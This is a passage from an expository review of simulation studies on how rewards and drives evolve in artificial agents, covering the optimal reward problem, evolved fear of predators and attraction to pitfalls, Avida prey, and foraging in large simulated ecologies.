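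The agent's remaining errors were partly useful. From state 0, its four actions lead to states 1, 2, 3 and 1, but it predicted 9, 10, 9 and 9. It valued 10 above 9, so it chose the action that leads to the neutral state 2 and avoided the harmful state 1. But from state 2, it predicted state 8 for three actions, one of which leads to harm.

Batali and Grundy suggest that the two networks adapted to each other's faults. Early evaluation networks were close to random, so an accurate model gave no advantage, and selection kept pairs of networks whose errors happened to produce good actions. Later evaluation networks had to work with models that were already distorted. This is an interpretation, since no experiment started one population with accurate models and another without. Batali and Grundy also never gave an agent the true fitness values as its evaluation, so their results show that inaccurate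 evaluations were good enough but don't show whether they were better than accurate ones.

### The best reward for a given learner

Singh and colleagues made that comparison in their 2009 experiment with hunger and thirst, which introduced what researchers now call the optimal reward problem. A 2010 paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to learners that can't observe everything relevant. The problem has four ingredients: a learner, a set of rewards it could use, a range of worlds with probabilities attached, and a fitness function F that scores whole lives. The solution is the reward with the highest expected fitness:

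best reward = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)],

where h is the life history that the learner produces in a randomly drawn world when it learns from reward r. Fitness itself is one of the candidate rewards, so the best reward can never do worse than fitness. It may do better, and by how much depends on the learner as well as the worlds.

The difference is large in a foraging example from the 2010 paper. A simulated bird lives on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

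The bird learns a model of what its actions do and plans with it at every step. The model is limited because it treats the current observation as complete. An observation contains the bird's position, whether it is hungry and whether a worm is on its square, but not which corridors the bird has just found empty. The bird therefore keeps expecting worms where it has eaten before.

The researchers searched over rewards with two parts. The first was for eating. The second was 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. An action repeated immediately gets 0, and one last taken ten steps ago gets 0.9. The table gives average results over 200 sampled worlds.

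| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With fitness as its reward, the bird got stuck and ate about one worm in its life, far fewer than a bird moving at random. With the best reward function, it searched the corridors systematically. An action it had not taken for ten steps earned 0.89 for novelty, about six times the reward for eating. The researchers chose this function solely for how many worms the bird ate, but anyone who read only the function would conclude that the bird cares mainly about novelty. The reward for eating still mattered, because without it the bird would rarely have eaten a worm even when standing on one.

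Singh and colleagues say that a major function of these indirect rewards is to compensate for such limitations. If a learner has enough time, a stable world and a good enough representation of it, a reward based on fitness alone will eventually lead it to the best behaviour. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom they quote, make a similar point about human preferences. An agent that fully understood the world would do best by simply maximizing its number of descendants, while one without that understanding gains from also valuing things like food and sex. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the argument to engineering, where a designer has to choose an agent's goals. The same researchers note in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own.

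The novelty reward does more than speed up learning. Engineers often add shaping rewards, which are designed to leave the best policy unchanged and whose influence fades as the agent learns. A reward with fading influence would not help the bird, because its model stays inadequate throughout its life and it has to keep exploring.

Like the thirst experiment, this one used a computer search. It therefore shows that a reward unlike fitness can be much better for a limited learner, but not that mutation and selection would find such a reward. In Batali and Grundy's populations, evolution did find inaccurate evaluations that worked, which is some evidence that it could.

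### If the world or the learner changed

An inherited error that helps agents in one world may harm them in another, or may harm agents that learn better. Neither Batali and Grundy nor Singh and colleagues moved their evolved agents to a world with different rules, so most of what follows is inference from how the agents work.

| Inherited distortion | Change | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value for even-numbered states | States 2, 10 and 14 become harmful | Learning leads agents into harm | Inferred |
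| High value for even-numbered states | Actions have new effects, fitness values stay the same | Agents start badly, then relearn | Inferred |
| Model that ignores the first two bits | Fitness comes to depend on those bits | Agents can't tell good states from bad | Inferred |
| High reward for novelty | New worms always appear in the same corridor | The bird keeps leaving to search empty corridors | Inferred |
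| High reward for novelty | The bird can remember which corridors it has checked | Fitness alone could guide it, and the novelty reward may distract it | Inferred from the argument about limited learners |
| Reward for opening boxes | Food is missing for the first half of life | Agents practise, then eat as soon as food appears | Tested, but the change was part of the search |

If states 2, 10 and 14 became harmful, the agent would show goal misgeneralization. It would learn to reach state 14 reliably, and more practice would only make it more reliable. The modelling agent would instead have a capability failure, because its predictions would no longer contain the information it needed. Further learning might not fix this, since 100 rounds of training did not remove the strong bias in its first bit.

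In the box experiment, from the same 2010 paper, food was kept in closed boxes, and an agent that opened one had to eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of the 54,000 reward functions tried penalized a hungry agent less if it had just opened a box. Agents with this reward function learned to reach and open boxes while they were still empty, so they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. But the researchers chose the reward function for its performance over lives with this same change, so the experiment doesn't show how it would handle a change it wasn't selected for.

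In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) tested populations under new conditions. His simulated creatures live in a small ecosystem where they can eat, reproduce and exchange items. Each inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each component will bring. It adjusts both to its own experience before passing them to its offspring. The rewards changed without outside intervention, and populations gave up a harmful behaviour that had at first been rewarding, did more of what helped them, and responded appropriately to new items that Bailey added.

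This recovery depended on parents passing on what they had experienced. Batali and Grundy's agents passed on only the weights they were born with, so a population that overvalued a newly harmful state would learn the same mistake every generation until mutations corrected it and selection spread them.

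## Evolved fear of predators and attraction to pitfalls

Inheriting a parent's experience is little help against predators, since an animal that dies in its first encounter has no chance to pass on what it learned. Kanagawa and Doya tested whether selection alone would produce an inherited fear of predators, and it often did, though not in every population. When they replaced the predators with pitfalls, the agents evolved to find the sight of the pitfalls rewarding.

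### Rewards for eating and moving

The design builds on a simpler simulation without predators. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) gave each agent two inherited reward weights, one for eating and one for the force of its movements. Moving used energy, so they expected eating to become rewarding and movement mildly unpleasant. The weights started near zero and evolved for 300 to 400 generations in populations of about 130 to 150 agents.

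Eating became rewarding in all five runs. Movement became slightly punishing in three but strongly rewarding in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for moving gives newborns a reason to explore before they have found any food, although it wastes energy once they know how to forage. When the food supply kept shifting from corner to corner, movement became mostly punishing in all five runs.

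Kanagawa and Doya also added poisonous food, which agents could distinguish from ordinary food by sight. Eating it reduced an agent's energy, yet in most runs it became rewarding, though less so than ordinary food. The agents still survived, so the error evidently did them little harm. In a smaller world, where agents ate about four and a half times as much per step, even the reward for ordinary food stayed small. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the reward for ordinary food drove evolution, while less important rewards could drift in many directions.

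When the two weights mutated at random without selection, they spread out, after enough steps, towards large positive and large negative values. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that selection favoured it, and agreement between separate runs is better evidence.

Populations in these worlds also needed fairly low energy costs to survive reliably. With the chosen costs, none of ten test populations died out within about a million steps. When Kanagawa and Doya doubled the energy an agent used just by being alive, nine out of ten died out.

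### A world with hunters

The later study has prey, predators and food on a flat square field. Prey eat the food by touching it, and predators eat prey the same way. Both see only what lies within a 120-degree arc in front of them. An agent's reward at each step is

r = w_eat · n + 0.01 · w_act · f + 0.1 · w_prey · s_prey + 0.1 · w_pred · s_pred.

Here n is the number of items just eaten, and f is the force of the agent's movement as a share of the maximum. The sensor readings s_prey and s_pred show how close the nearest visible prey and predator are. They range from 0 when none is in range to 1 on contact. The four w's are the inherited weights.

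Suppose a prey agent has a w_pred of −20 and a predator is close enough to give a reading of 0.8. The agent receives a reward of 0.1 × (−20) × 0.8 = −1.6 for every step the predator stays in view at that distance. If the agent's weight for eating were 16, ten such steps would cancel the reward from one meal. With a w_pred of +20, the agent would gain 1.6 per step and would learn to keep predators in sight.

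A prey agent gains one unit of energy per food item and loses some at every step, partly for being alive and partly in proportion to the force it uses. A predator gains 60 per cent of the energy held by each prey it eats but uses energy about ten times as fast as prey do. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero. Otherwise, it has a chance of dying at each step, which rises steeply when its energy is low and more gradually with age.

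Each child has a single parent, and the chance of a birth at each step depends on the parent's energy e:

b(e) = κ / (1 + exp(ζ − βe)).

The birth rate follows an S-shaped curve. The constant κ sets its maximum, while ζ and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. Kanagawa and Doya intended prey to need about 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce and predators 240 to 260. The child inherits its parent's four weights with random changes, but starts with a new, untrained neural network.

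No rule rewards staying away from predators, and energy doesn't enter the reward formula, so selection acts on w_pred only through the behaviour that prey learn from it. But prey see only ahead, so they can learn to end the punishment by turning their back on a predator, which brings the reading to zero even if the predator is still chasing them.

### Fear in three runs, attraction in two

Kanagawa and Doya ran the default world five times, for 10.24 million steps each. This gave 473 to 501 generations of prey but only 47 to 59 of predators. Both populations rose and fell in cycles of roughly a million steps.

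Eating became rewarding for both species in every run, and moving became rewarding for prey. The sight of a predator became mostly punishing for prey in three runs and mostly rewarding in two. In those two runs, prey also found the sight of each other strongly rewarding. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups may have made it less necessary for individual prey to avoid predators. The predators in the same two runs evolved almost no reward for seeing prey, perhaps because prey that approach predators are easy to catch even without that reward.

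Chance could explain some of this split. Each birth adds noise to every weight, including occasional large jumps. With these settings, a weight that had no effect on survival would probably end up more than ten units from zero after 480 generations, and would be as likely to be negative as positive. A three-to-two split between runs would therefore be unsurprising for such a weight, so the case for selection depends more on comparisons between lineages and between worlds.

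### Two lineages in one population

In one of the three runs where fear prevailed, prey split into two lineages at about five million steps. One lineage mostly had positive weights for seeing both predators and other prey. In the other, both weights were mostly negative, typically between −40 and 0 for predators and between −30 and 0 for prey.

Prey in the first lineage also formed larger groups than prey in the second, which were more often alone and turned more sharply when a predator was near. Between eight and nine million steps, the second lineage overtook the first in numbers. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that grouping and individual escape are two workable strategies that can coexist. The other runs branched in similar ways. Every run contained some prey that found predators rewarding and some that found them punishing, so "three against two" describes only the majority in each population.

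This comparison links the inherited weights to behaviour, which the weights alone could not do. It doesn't show which weight mattered, because the lineages differed in both and may have differed in others. The measure of avoidance is also limited, because the difference in force between an agent's left and right sides shows that the agent turned but not that it escaped.

In an earlier version of the study, almost every lineage that feared predators also found other prey rewarding, and Kanagawa and Doya concluded that fear did not evolve without a reward for grouping. In the revised study's branching run, however, most of the prey that feared predators found other prey punishing. The link between fear and grouping evidently depends on details of the simulation.

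How prey evolve to respond to predators may also depend on how the predators choose their targets. In *Boids of a Feather Flock Together*, van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina (2026) evolved simulated prey whose movement combined three tendencies that kept the flock together and orderly with three ways of escaping (turning aside, heading directly away from the predator and weaving). All prey in a simulation shared the same coefficients for these six tendencies, and each set of coefficients was scored by how many prey were alive at the end. When predators aimed for the centre of the visible prey, evolution favoured individual escape. When they aimed for the nearest prey, a random one or the one furthest from the centre, the prey largely kept flocking.

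Against all four kinds of hunter, evolution gave little weight to heading directly away and more to turning aside and weaving. Prey could therefore avoid capture with little direct repulsion from the predator's position, the tendency that most resembles a negative w_pred. The five trials for each kind of hunter often produced different mixtures of these movements. No trial could have produced attraction to predators, because van Haren and colleagues did not allow coefficients below zero.

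### Better hunters and scarcer food

Kanagawa and Doya varied how easily predators could hunt by changing the width of their mouths, the only part of the body that can catch prey. When the mouths were wider, the sight of a predator became more punishing for prey, the sight of other prey became more rewarding, and eating became less rewarding. This supports the idea that predators select for fear, since only the danger they posed had changed.

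Food supply had little effect on fear of predators, possibly because scarce food hurt both predators and prey, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Scarcity did make the sight of other prey more punishing, as expected if they were mainly competitors for food.

These comparisons leave out the populations that collapsed. They exclude eight of the thirteen runs in the richest food setting and one of the six runs with the widest mouths, in which the predators went extinct. The exclusions are understandable, since prey cannot keep evolving against extinct predators, but they limit the findings to worlds where both species survived.

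In the excluded wide-mouth run, prey numbers dropped suddenly before the predators died out. The average w_pred among prey fell sharply at around the same time, which suggests that predators were eating many of the less fearful prey. If so, the results leave out a run in which selection for fear was strong.

### Why pitfalls became attractive

To find out whether any danger would produce fear, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. An agent lost 10 units of energy when it touched one, and since prey in the main experiment typically needed 10 to 20 units to survive, one collision could be disastrous. A new inherited weight set the reward for seeing a pitfall.

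Five of the seven runs were reported, and in all five the sight of a pitfall became rewarding. Drift is a less plausible explanation for this agreement than for the three-to-two split over predators, although five runs is a small sample.

Kanagawa and Doya attribute the attraction to food that accumulated around the pitfalls. Food appeared at random places across the field, but agents ate less of it near the pitfalls, so an agent attracted to pitfalls found more to eat. In the earlier version of the study, agents with a higher reward for seeing pitfalls also had more offspring. The pitfall had become a proxy for food, and approaching pitfalls benefited agents on average even though the pitfalls harmed them.

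In that earlier version, more than 80 per cent of the agents died by crashing into pitfalls, whereas predators ate only about 1 per cent of the prey in the default world. So how often a hazard killed agents did not determine whether they evolved to avoid it. Selection favoured approaching a hazard when agents that did so left more descendants than agents that stayed away.

The reward formula may have made the collisions worse. An agent would do best to feed near a pitfall without touching it, but a single weight on closeness cannot express that preference, because a positive weight makes the reward grow all the way to the point of contact. The reward also leaves out the energy lost in a collision, so the agent is not punished for it. A separate inherited weight for damage might have let agents learn to seek the food while keeping a safe distance.

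Kanagawa and Doya take the result as a sign that active hunting is important in the evolution of fear. The experiment can't establish this, because pitfalls and predators differ in several ways. Predators move, their successful attacks are always fatal, and uneaten food does not pile up around them in a fixed place. A better control would keep the pitfalls but remove the food that collects beside them. If the sight of a pitfall then became punishing, the food would explain the original difference, and fear could evolve without hunting.

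In another experiment in the earlier version, predators could still move, eat and reproduce, but their reward weights stayed close to zero, so they never learned to hunt well. Fear still evolved in more of the prey than it did against skilled predators, usually together with a negative reward for seeing other prey. Fear can therefore evolve without skilled hunting. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that good hunters follow prey and so may lead other prey to food, which would make approaching these hunters less harmful than it seems.

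Kanagawa and Doya never moved an evolved population from one of these worlds to another. The mechanism suggests that agents from the pitfall world would still inherit a reward for seeing pitfalls, so newborns would learn to approach them even in a world where food no longer gathered around pitfalls, which would be goal misgeneralization. Agents that feared predators might waste effort avoiding harmless ones. Researchers could test these predictions with the existing simulation.

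### Predators that evolved in Avida

Experiments in Avida did move prey to new conditions. In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence* (Wagner, Zaman and colleagues, 2013), programs moved around a grid of 251 by 251 cells, ate food from the cells and could look up to ten cells ahead. A program had to eat ten units of food before it could reproduce. As in the trail experiments, the programs inherited their behaviour as code.

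Every population started with nine identical prey programs that moved at random and tried to eat wherever they were. In one set of 30 populations, mutation could insert an instruction for attacking other programs. Programs that used it successfully became predators and gained 10 per cent of the food their victim had consumed. In another 30 populations, predators could not evolve. All the populations ran for two million updates, or about 19,500 generations of prey.

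In 27 of the 30 populations with predators, prey evolved a new way of moving, with many more steps. Prey in the other three, and in every population without predators, behaved much like their ancestors. Prey that lived with predators also used sensor information in about 9.4 per cent of the instructions they executed, compared with 5.0 per cent for prey that evolved without predators. Adding barriers that blocked movement made no detectable difference, so a more complicated landscape did not have the same effect as predators.

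To test whether the change in prey movement was avoidance, Wagner and colleagues took predators from the middle of each run and placed them with prey from earlier and later points in the same run. The predators made fewer successful attacks on the later prey. Removing predators from fully evolved populations reduced prey movement by an average of 21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 2 to 41 per cent), which shows that some of this movement was a response to predators, although the estimate is imprecise. A new way of moving evolved in 27 of the 30 populations, but the attack rates are averages across populations, so we can't tell from them how many evolved a drive to avoid predators.

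Prey improved by more than becoming faster or using more information. Attacks became less successful even during periods when the use of sensory information hardly changed. Wagner and colleagues call this a strategy chase, in which prey keep trying different behaviors that are no more complex than earlier ones, and predators have to follow. Grouping and escape similarly coexisted among Kanagawa and Doya's prey, where different responses to the same threat could also work.

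### Prey in worlds without their predators

Wagner and colleagues tested whether avoidance becomes a burden when there is nothing to avoid. They placed prey from both sets of populations together in a new world without predators, turned off mutation, and let the prey compete for 200 generations. Each population from one set competed against each of the 30 populations from the other.

Prey that had evolved with predators usually won. Their median population ended up in the majority in 23.5 of its 30 contests, compared with 7 for the median population of prey that had evolved alone. The advantage grew when food returned at a quarter of the original rate. The prey that had evolved alone might have been expected to do better in a world without predators, since they had spent their entire evolution in one.

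The way the prey searched for food explains this result. Wagner and colleagues altered the sensors so that they always reported no food in sight. This reduced the fitness of prey that had evolved with predators by about 10 per cent, and the fitness of other prey by less than 1 per cent. Code that had evolved for noticing and avoiding predators had apparently become useful for noticing and approaching food. Better use of the senses carried over to the new world, but the experiment doesn't show that avoiding predators itself helped there.

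O'Donnell, Parigi and colleagues (2014), in *The Roles of Standing Genetic Variation and Evolutionary History*, asked whether evolving with predators also prepares prey for unfamiliar ones. They took one prey population that had evolved with predators and one that had evolved without them, and from each made 90 new populations with different amounts of genetic variation. All 180 then evolved for about 500 generations alongside copies of the same predators, which could not evolve. Finally, they had the resulting populations compete, both with a different set of predators present and with none.

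In every comparison, prey whose ancestors had evolved with predators ended with a larger average share than prey whose ancestors had not, whether or not predators were present. Genetic variety mattered much less. Both groups had lived with the same predators during the 500 generations, so the difference between them came from their earlier history. O'Donnell and colleagues conclude that adapting an existing defence is easier than evolving one from nothing.

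The 180 populations provide less evidence than 180 independently evolved ones would, because all 90 with a history of predators came from a single earlier population and all 90 without came from another. If one of those two founding populations happened to forage unusually well, its descendants would have had an advantage unrelated to predators. Wagner and colleagues' competitions are stronger evidence on this point because their 60 populations evolved separately from the start.

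O'Donnell and colleagues also recorded how often prey moved, turned and looked, with and without the unfamiliar predators. Prey with a history of predators had evolved to turn much more often, but they hardly changed how much they turned when a predator was present, so most of what they had evolved was a constant habit. Turning often may make prey harder to catch, but prey that do it all the time are not avoiding anything in particular. In Wagner and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, prey moved less when the predators were gone, which is better evidence of a drive.

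## Foraging in large simulated ecologies

Avida prey that had evolved with predators were also better at finding food, because they made more use of their senses. What an agent can sense and the size of its world also affect which foraging habits evolve. Bejjani and colleagues varied both in their ecology, which has no rewards and held more than 60,000 agents in its largest worlds. In the most elaborate habit that evolved, agents left the sea, ate the remains of others that had died inland, and returned to the water before they died of thirst.

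### Water, energy and biomass

Every action in this ecology uses water and energy, and agents also need biomass, the material of their bodies, to produce a child. Used water returns to the ground and flows downhill to the nearest body of water. Used energy disappears, but more grows slowly on biomass that lies free. The total amount of biomass never changes, and it doesn't move by itself. When an agent dies, everything it carried stays in the cell where it died.

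All agents sense their own age, health and stores, and any resources in the cell they occupy. Some populations also have a compass that shows which of four directions an agent is facing, and some can see the seven-by-seven square of cells around them. A network of 10,000 to 25,000 parameters turns these readings into an action, such as turning, stepping forward or eating. The networks have no memory and change only by mutation between generations, so an agent that has wandered inland can't recall the way it came.

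### How food piled up inland

Bejjani and colleagues describe a typical run without a compass, in a world of 256 by 256 cells that was part sea and part beach. By step 5,000, all the agents that had started on land had died from lack of water, while those in the sea had multiplied on the rich supplies there. Occasionally one stumbled ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on the beach. By step 50,000, these deaths had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass on land. The sea now held too little biomass for many agents to reproduce, and the population shrank. By step 125,000, almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died around step 185,000.

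Each lost agent permanently removed a little biomass from the sea, and the losses added up until the sea could no longer support a population. This could happen without any single agent behaving very badly. The process also created a large reward for any agent that could walk ashore, eat and get back.

In a matching run with a compass, the population again shrank while biomass accumulated on the beach. Some agents used the compass to drift into the corners of the world, where they were relatively safe. Around step 150,000, agents began travelling back and forth between land and water, a behaviour the researchers call mining, and by step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. The population then stayed fairly stable until the run ended at two million steps.

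An agent without memory could make the trip by using its own water level as a cue. It might walk in one compass direction while it has plenty of water and in the opposite direction when it runs low. That would be a drive to move in a particular direction, triggered by thirst and fixed in the inherited policy. This rule is a guess, because Bejjani and colleagues recorded the populations' behavior but did not work out how the evolved networks produced it.

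### World size and the compass

The researchers counted a run as mining if the free biomass on land fell by at least 10 per cent from its peak. They ran the beach world four times for each combination of size and sensors, scaling the starting population with the area.

| Cells per side | Agents at the start | With compass: runs that mined / died out | Without compass: runs that mined / died out |
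|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| 128 | 512 | 3 / 1 | 0 / 4 |
| 64 | 128 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 4 |

Mining evolved in 17 of the 20 runs with a compass and in one of the 20 without. In the smallest world, one population mined and later died out, so its run is counted under both mining and extinction. In the largest world, three populations without a compass survived all two million steps without ever mining.

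The 10 per cent threshold covers very different amounts of clearing. Populations that mined with a compass removed on average about 14 per cent of the biomass on land in the largest world, 45 per cent in the 256-cell world, 58 per cent in the 128-cell world and 82 per cent in the 64-cell world. A short trip reaches most of a small beach because it has no distant interior. But the largest world has 16 times the area of the 256-cell world, so if biomass per cell is similar, 14 per cent there would be about five times as much food as 45 per cent in the 256-cell world.

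Four runs per setting are too few to say much about timing, and the paper's main text contradicts itself on it, stating that mining happens sooner in smaller worlds and then, in the next sentence, that it is discovered much faster in larger ones. An appendix settles the question with 192 further runs (64 of each sensor type in the 128-cell world and 32 of each in the 512-cell world), in which mining came sooner in the larger world.

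The researchers used a survival model to estimate the rate at which populations that had not yet started mining began to do so. This rate was about six times as high in the larger world (95 per cent confidence interval 3.6 to 10.2) and about 35 times as high with a compass (13.5 to 88.6). Populations in the larger world went extinct at about a twenty-fifth of the rate in the smaller one.

"Sooner" could mislead here, because a population that dies early never gets the chance to mine. In the original four-run experiments, the compass populations that did mine began after about 58,000 steps on average in both of these worlds. The larger world may therefore have helped mainly by keeping populations alive long enough and making them more likely to discover mining, with little effect on how quickly successful populations discovered it.

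### Why larger worlds helped

Bejjani and colleagues conclude that a large world is more than an average of small ones. They divided the same total area and number of starting agents into four worlds of 512 cells per side, 16 of 256 or 64 of 128. Among agents with a compass, mining evolved in all four large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but it was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations died out.

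That conclusion is right, but the explanation may be fairly simple. When small worlds are joined, agents from one area can resettle another where all the agents have died, and a lineage that discovers mining can spread. A larger population also produces more mutants. Bejjani and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the study, as saying that a larger population is less likely to be "wiped out by something pathological early on".

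In worlds with 256 cells per side, changing the starting population made almost no difference, because every population reached a similar size within 50,000 steps. With more initial biomass, mining became more frequent, extinction became rarer, and the average peak population in surviving runs rose from about 1,600 in the poorest setting to about 5,400 in the richest. This suggests that the number of agents a world can support matters more than its area, although extra food also directly helps agents survive.

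Larger worlds also made the outcome depend less on the agents' design. In the 256-cell world, every population with a very small network died out, as did half of those with the largest network tested. In the 512-cell world, populations with either network size mined consistently and survived. Someone who had tried only the smaller world might have concluded that these networks couldn't produce mining.

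The mutation rate still had to be moderate. In the 256-cell world, mining evolved in at least three of four runs across a roughly thirteenfold range of rates. Populations died out at lower rates because agents changed too little to develop new behaviour, and at very high rates because the population became unstable.

### Coasts with no simple way back

On the beach, an agent with a compass can return to the water by heading in a fixed direction. Bejjani and colleagues also tried four coastlines where this strategy is easier or harder to use, all in worlds of 512 cells per side, with four runs for each combination.

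| Terrain | With compass: runs that mined / died out | Without compass: runs that mined / died out |
|---|---|---|
| Island | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Isthmus | 4 / 0 | 1 / 3 |
| Channel | 3 / 1 | 0 / 4 |
| Lake | 2 / 2 | 2 / 4 |

On the island and the isthmus, an agent anywhere on land reaches water by walking straight east or west. Around a lake or along a channel, the right direction depends on which shore the agent is on, and an agent that sees only its own cell cannot tell this directly. The researchers suggest that this is why populations with a compass sometimes died out there. The counts fit this explanation, but the difference is only three extinctions in eight runs compared with none in eight.

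The island was also the easiest terrain for agents without a compass, probably because an agent there can reach the sea by walking straight in any direction. Even so, island populations with a compass cleared 94 to 95 per cent of the biomass on land, while the three that mined without one cleared 31 to 47 per cent.

Around the lake, mining evolved in two runs with a compass and two without. The compass may have helped mining populations last, since the two that had it survived to the end, while the other two died out after more than a million steps. Along the channel, three of four populations with a compass mined, even though no single direction was correct there. Separate lineages may have evolved on the two banks, each using a direction that worked on its own side.

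The researchers observed each population on the coast where it evolved, so the results show which habits can evolve on each coast but not how those habits transfer. If beach agents do rely on a fixed compass direction as a proxy for water, thirsty agents moved to a mirror-image beach would walk competently in that direction, but it would take them further inland. A population that evolved on the island might do better, because more than one direction leads to the sea there.

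Even without being moved, the agents faced one kind of change, because they kept altering the food supply. In one of the largest beach worlds, agents cleared much of the shore, then biomass built up again at its two ends and groups of agents there resumed mining. On an island, agents began to die inland once mining became difficult, which left a new wall of biomass for later agents to clear. So the advantage of travelling inland rose and fell with the agents' own successes and failures.

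### What sight changed

Bejjani and colleagues tested vision in an ocean world, where agents did not have to travel between land and water. All agents had a compass and could attack, but only half the populations could see. The results are averages over four runs.

| Cells per side | Population: with sight / blind | Attacks as a share of actions: with sight / blind | Kills per attack: with sight / blind |
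|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 63,198 / 22,788 | 1.5% / 6.5% | 0.73 / 0.24 |
| 512 | 16,345 / 7,323 | 1.5% / 4.5% | 0.75 / 0.38 |
| 256 | 4,213 / 2,473 | 1.4% / 2.1% | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| 128 | 1,092 / 848 | 1.1% / 14.8% | 0.78 / 0.85 |

The same ocean supported more agents when they could see, and this advantage grew with the size of the world. The sighted population was about 1.3 times the blind population in the smallest world and 2.8 times in the largest. In the 512-cell world, sighted agents spent 26 per cent of their actions moving and 53 per cent eating, while blind agents spent 42 per cent moving and 40 per cent eating. The sighted agents apparently went to food they could see and wasted fewer steps searching.

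The range of vision mattered only up to a point. Agents that saw a three-by-three square of cells behaved much like blind ones, and widening the view from seven by seven to nine by nine changed little. The wider view may have been of limited use because the agents forgot what they saw by the next step.

The attack results are harder to interpret, because a high kill rate doesn't prove that an agent picked a target. One attack hits every agent in a three-by-three square in front of the attacker, so it can kill several at once. Blind agents sometimes gathered in dense clusters, where an unaimed attack would hit another agent, and in a few of the smaller worlds they averaged about one kill per attack. The 14.8 per cent in the bottom row is also misleading, because it comes almost entirely from one population that was dying out. In the other three blind runs at that size, attacks made up about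 1 per cent of actions, similar to the share among sighted agents.

In the two largest worlds, agents with sight attacked less often than blind agents but killed more per attack, which is the stronger evidence that attacks were targeted. Bejjani and colleagues call this predation because an attacker can eat what its victim leaves behind. But killing a neighbour also removes a competitor, and the number of kills doesn't show how often attackers ate the remains.

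Another experiment halved the damage of an attack, so that it no longer killed immediately. Agents in these populations attacked less often and spent more time looking for food. Only the strength of the attack had changed, which supports the idea that selection had maintained frequent attacks because they benefited the attackers.

### When going to the nearest item is enough

Better senses don't help if a simpler rule already works. In *Environmental requirements for the use of social information by artificial life agents*, Charterton, Borg and Ekárt (2026) investigated when foragers would evolve to use information from one another. Their agents moved around a rectangular field of food and poison, and consumed any item they touched. Each agent carried a beacon that looked brighter to others when the agent had more energy or was closer. In principle, a hungry agent could learn something by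 watching the brightest beacon in view.

The researchers tried ten combinations of inputs. Four gave information about the nearest item or the agent itself, two gave information about the brightest neighbour but not the location of any item, and four combined both kinds. A method called NEAT evolved the structure of the agents' networks as well as the weights. Unlike the agents of Bejjani and colleagues, these agents had an explicit score, which rose by 10 for each food item and fell by 10 for each poison item. A run succeeded if the score reached 150, which meant eating 15 more food items than poison items. The researchers did 20,000 runs of up to 120 generations each, with different numbers of agents and items.

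Agents that sensed only items and themselves succeeded most often, followed by those that also sensed their neighbours. Agents that relied only on their neighbours almost never succeeded. Charterton and colleagues gave these agents another 50 runs of 1,000 generations each, and none reached the threshold.

The successful rule only required a network to connect the position of the nearest item directly to the two outputs that moved the agent. Between 9 and 11 per cent of the successes with item information alone came in the first generation, before selection had changed anything. Adding social inputs increased the number of connections that had to be right, and only about 1 per cent of the successes with both kinds of information came in the first generation.

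The most successful agents sensed only where the nearest item was. They couldn't tell food from poison, so their drive was towards items in general. This proxy for food worked in fields that always had at least as much food as poison, and it worked better as the share of food rose. If most items were poisonous, it would presumably kill the agents.

Charterton and colleagues conclude that their world was too simple to show whether social information can help. The layout of the food may have made social information especially unhelpful. Food items disappeared when eaten and did not grow in clusters, so a well-fed neighbour was a sign of where food had been but little help in finding more. The researchers propose clustering the food, among other changes, to make social information more useful.

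### Swarming after the food was gone

Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System*, simulated 300 foragers among 400 fixed patches that regrew after foragers fed on them. Foragers on the same patch shared its yield, so each got less food when others were there. But they could see only a limited distance, and because the patches didn't move, another forager might be a sign of a patch they couldn't see.

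The foragers' networks, unlike those in the ocean and beach worlds, had memory. Evolution again used an explicit score, the amount of food a forager had stored at the end of a run. No part of the score rewarded staying together. In each of 2,000 generations, the computer generated 300 slightly different networks, let them forage in the same world, and shifted the next generation towards those that scored best.

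The evolved foragers sometimes followed one another or gathered in groups, but that could have been a side effect of crowding around food. Chaturvedi and colleagues therefore put ten foragers with the same evolved network in a world without food patches. The foragers still gathered, and the average distance from each one to its nearest neighbour fell to about 17 units, less than twice a forager's diameter. When the researchers switched off the foragers' ability to sense each other, the foragers circled near their starting points and the distance stayed at about 36 units.

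The group formed faster and packed more tightly when the researchers held each forager's food store at a fixed low level than when they held it at a high level. The researchers relate this to theories of foraging under risk, in which a hungry animal accepts gambles that a well-fed one avoids.

Two of the network's 40 internal units tracked the amount of stored food. The researchers forced these units into the state that normally indicated a low store and measured how long a forager took to reach a stationary neighbour. With a store of 20, it arrived after 86 steps instead of 1,411. With a store of 35, it arrived after 709 steps, while an unaltered forager had not arrived after 10,000. This is unusually direct evidence about a drive, because the researchers changed the behaviour by altering an internal signal without changing the actual store.

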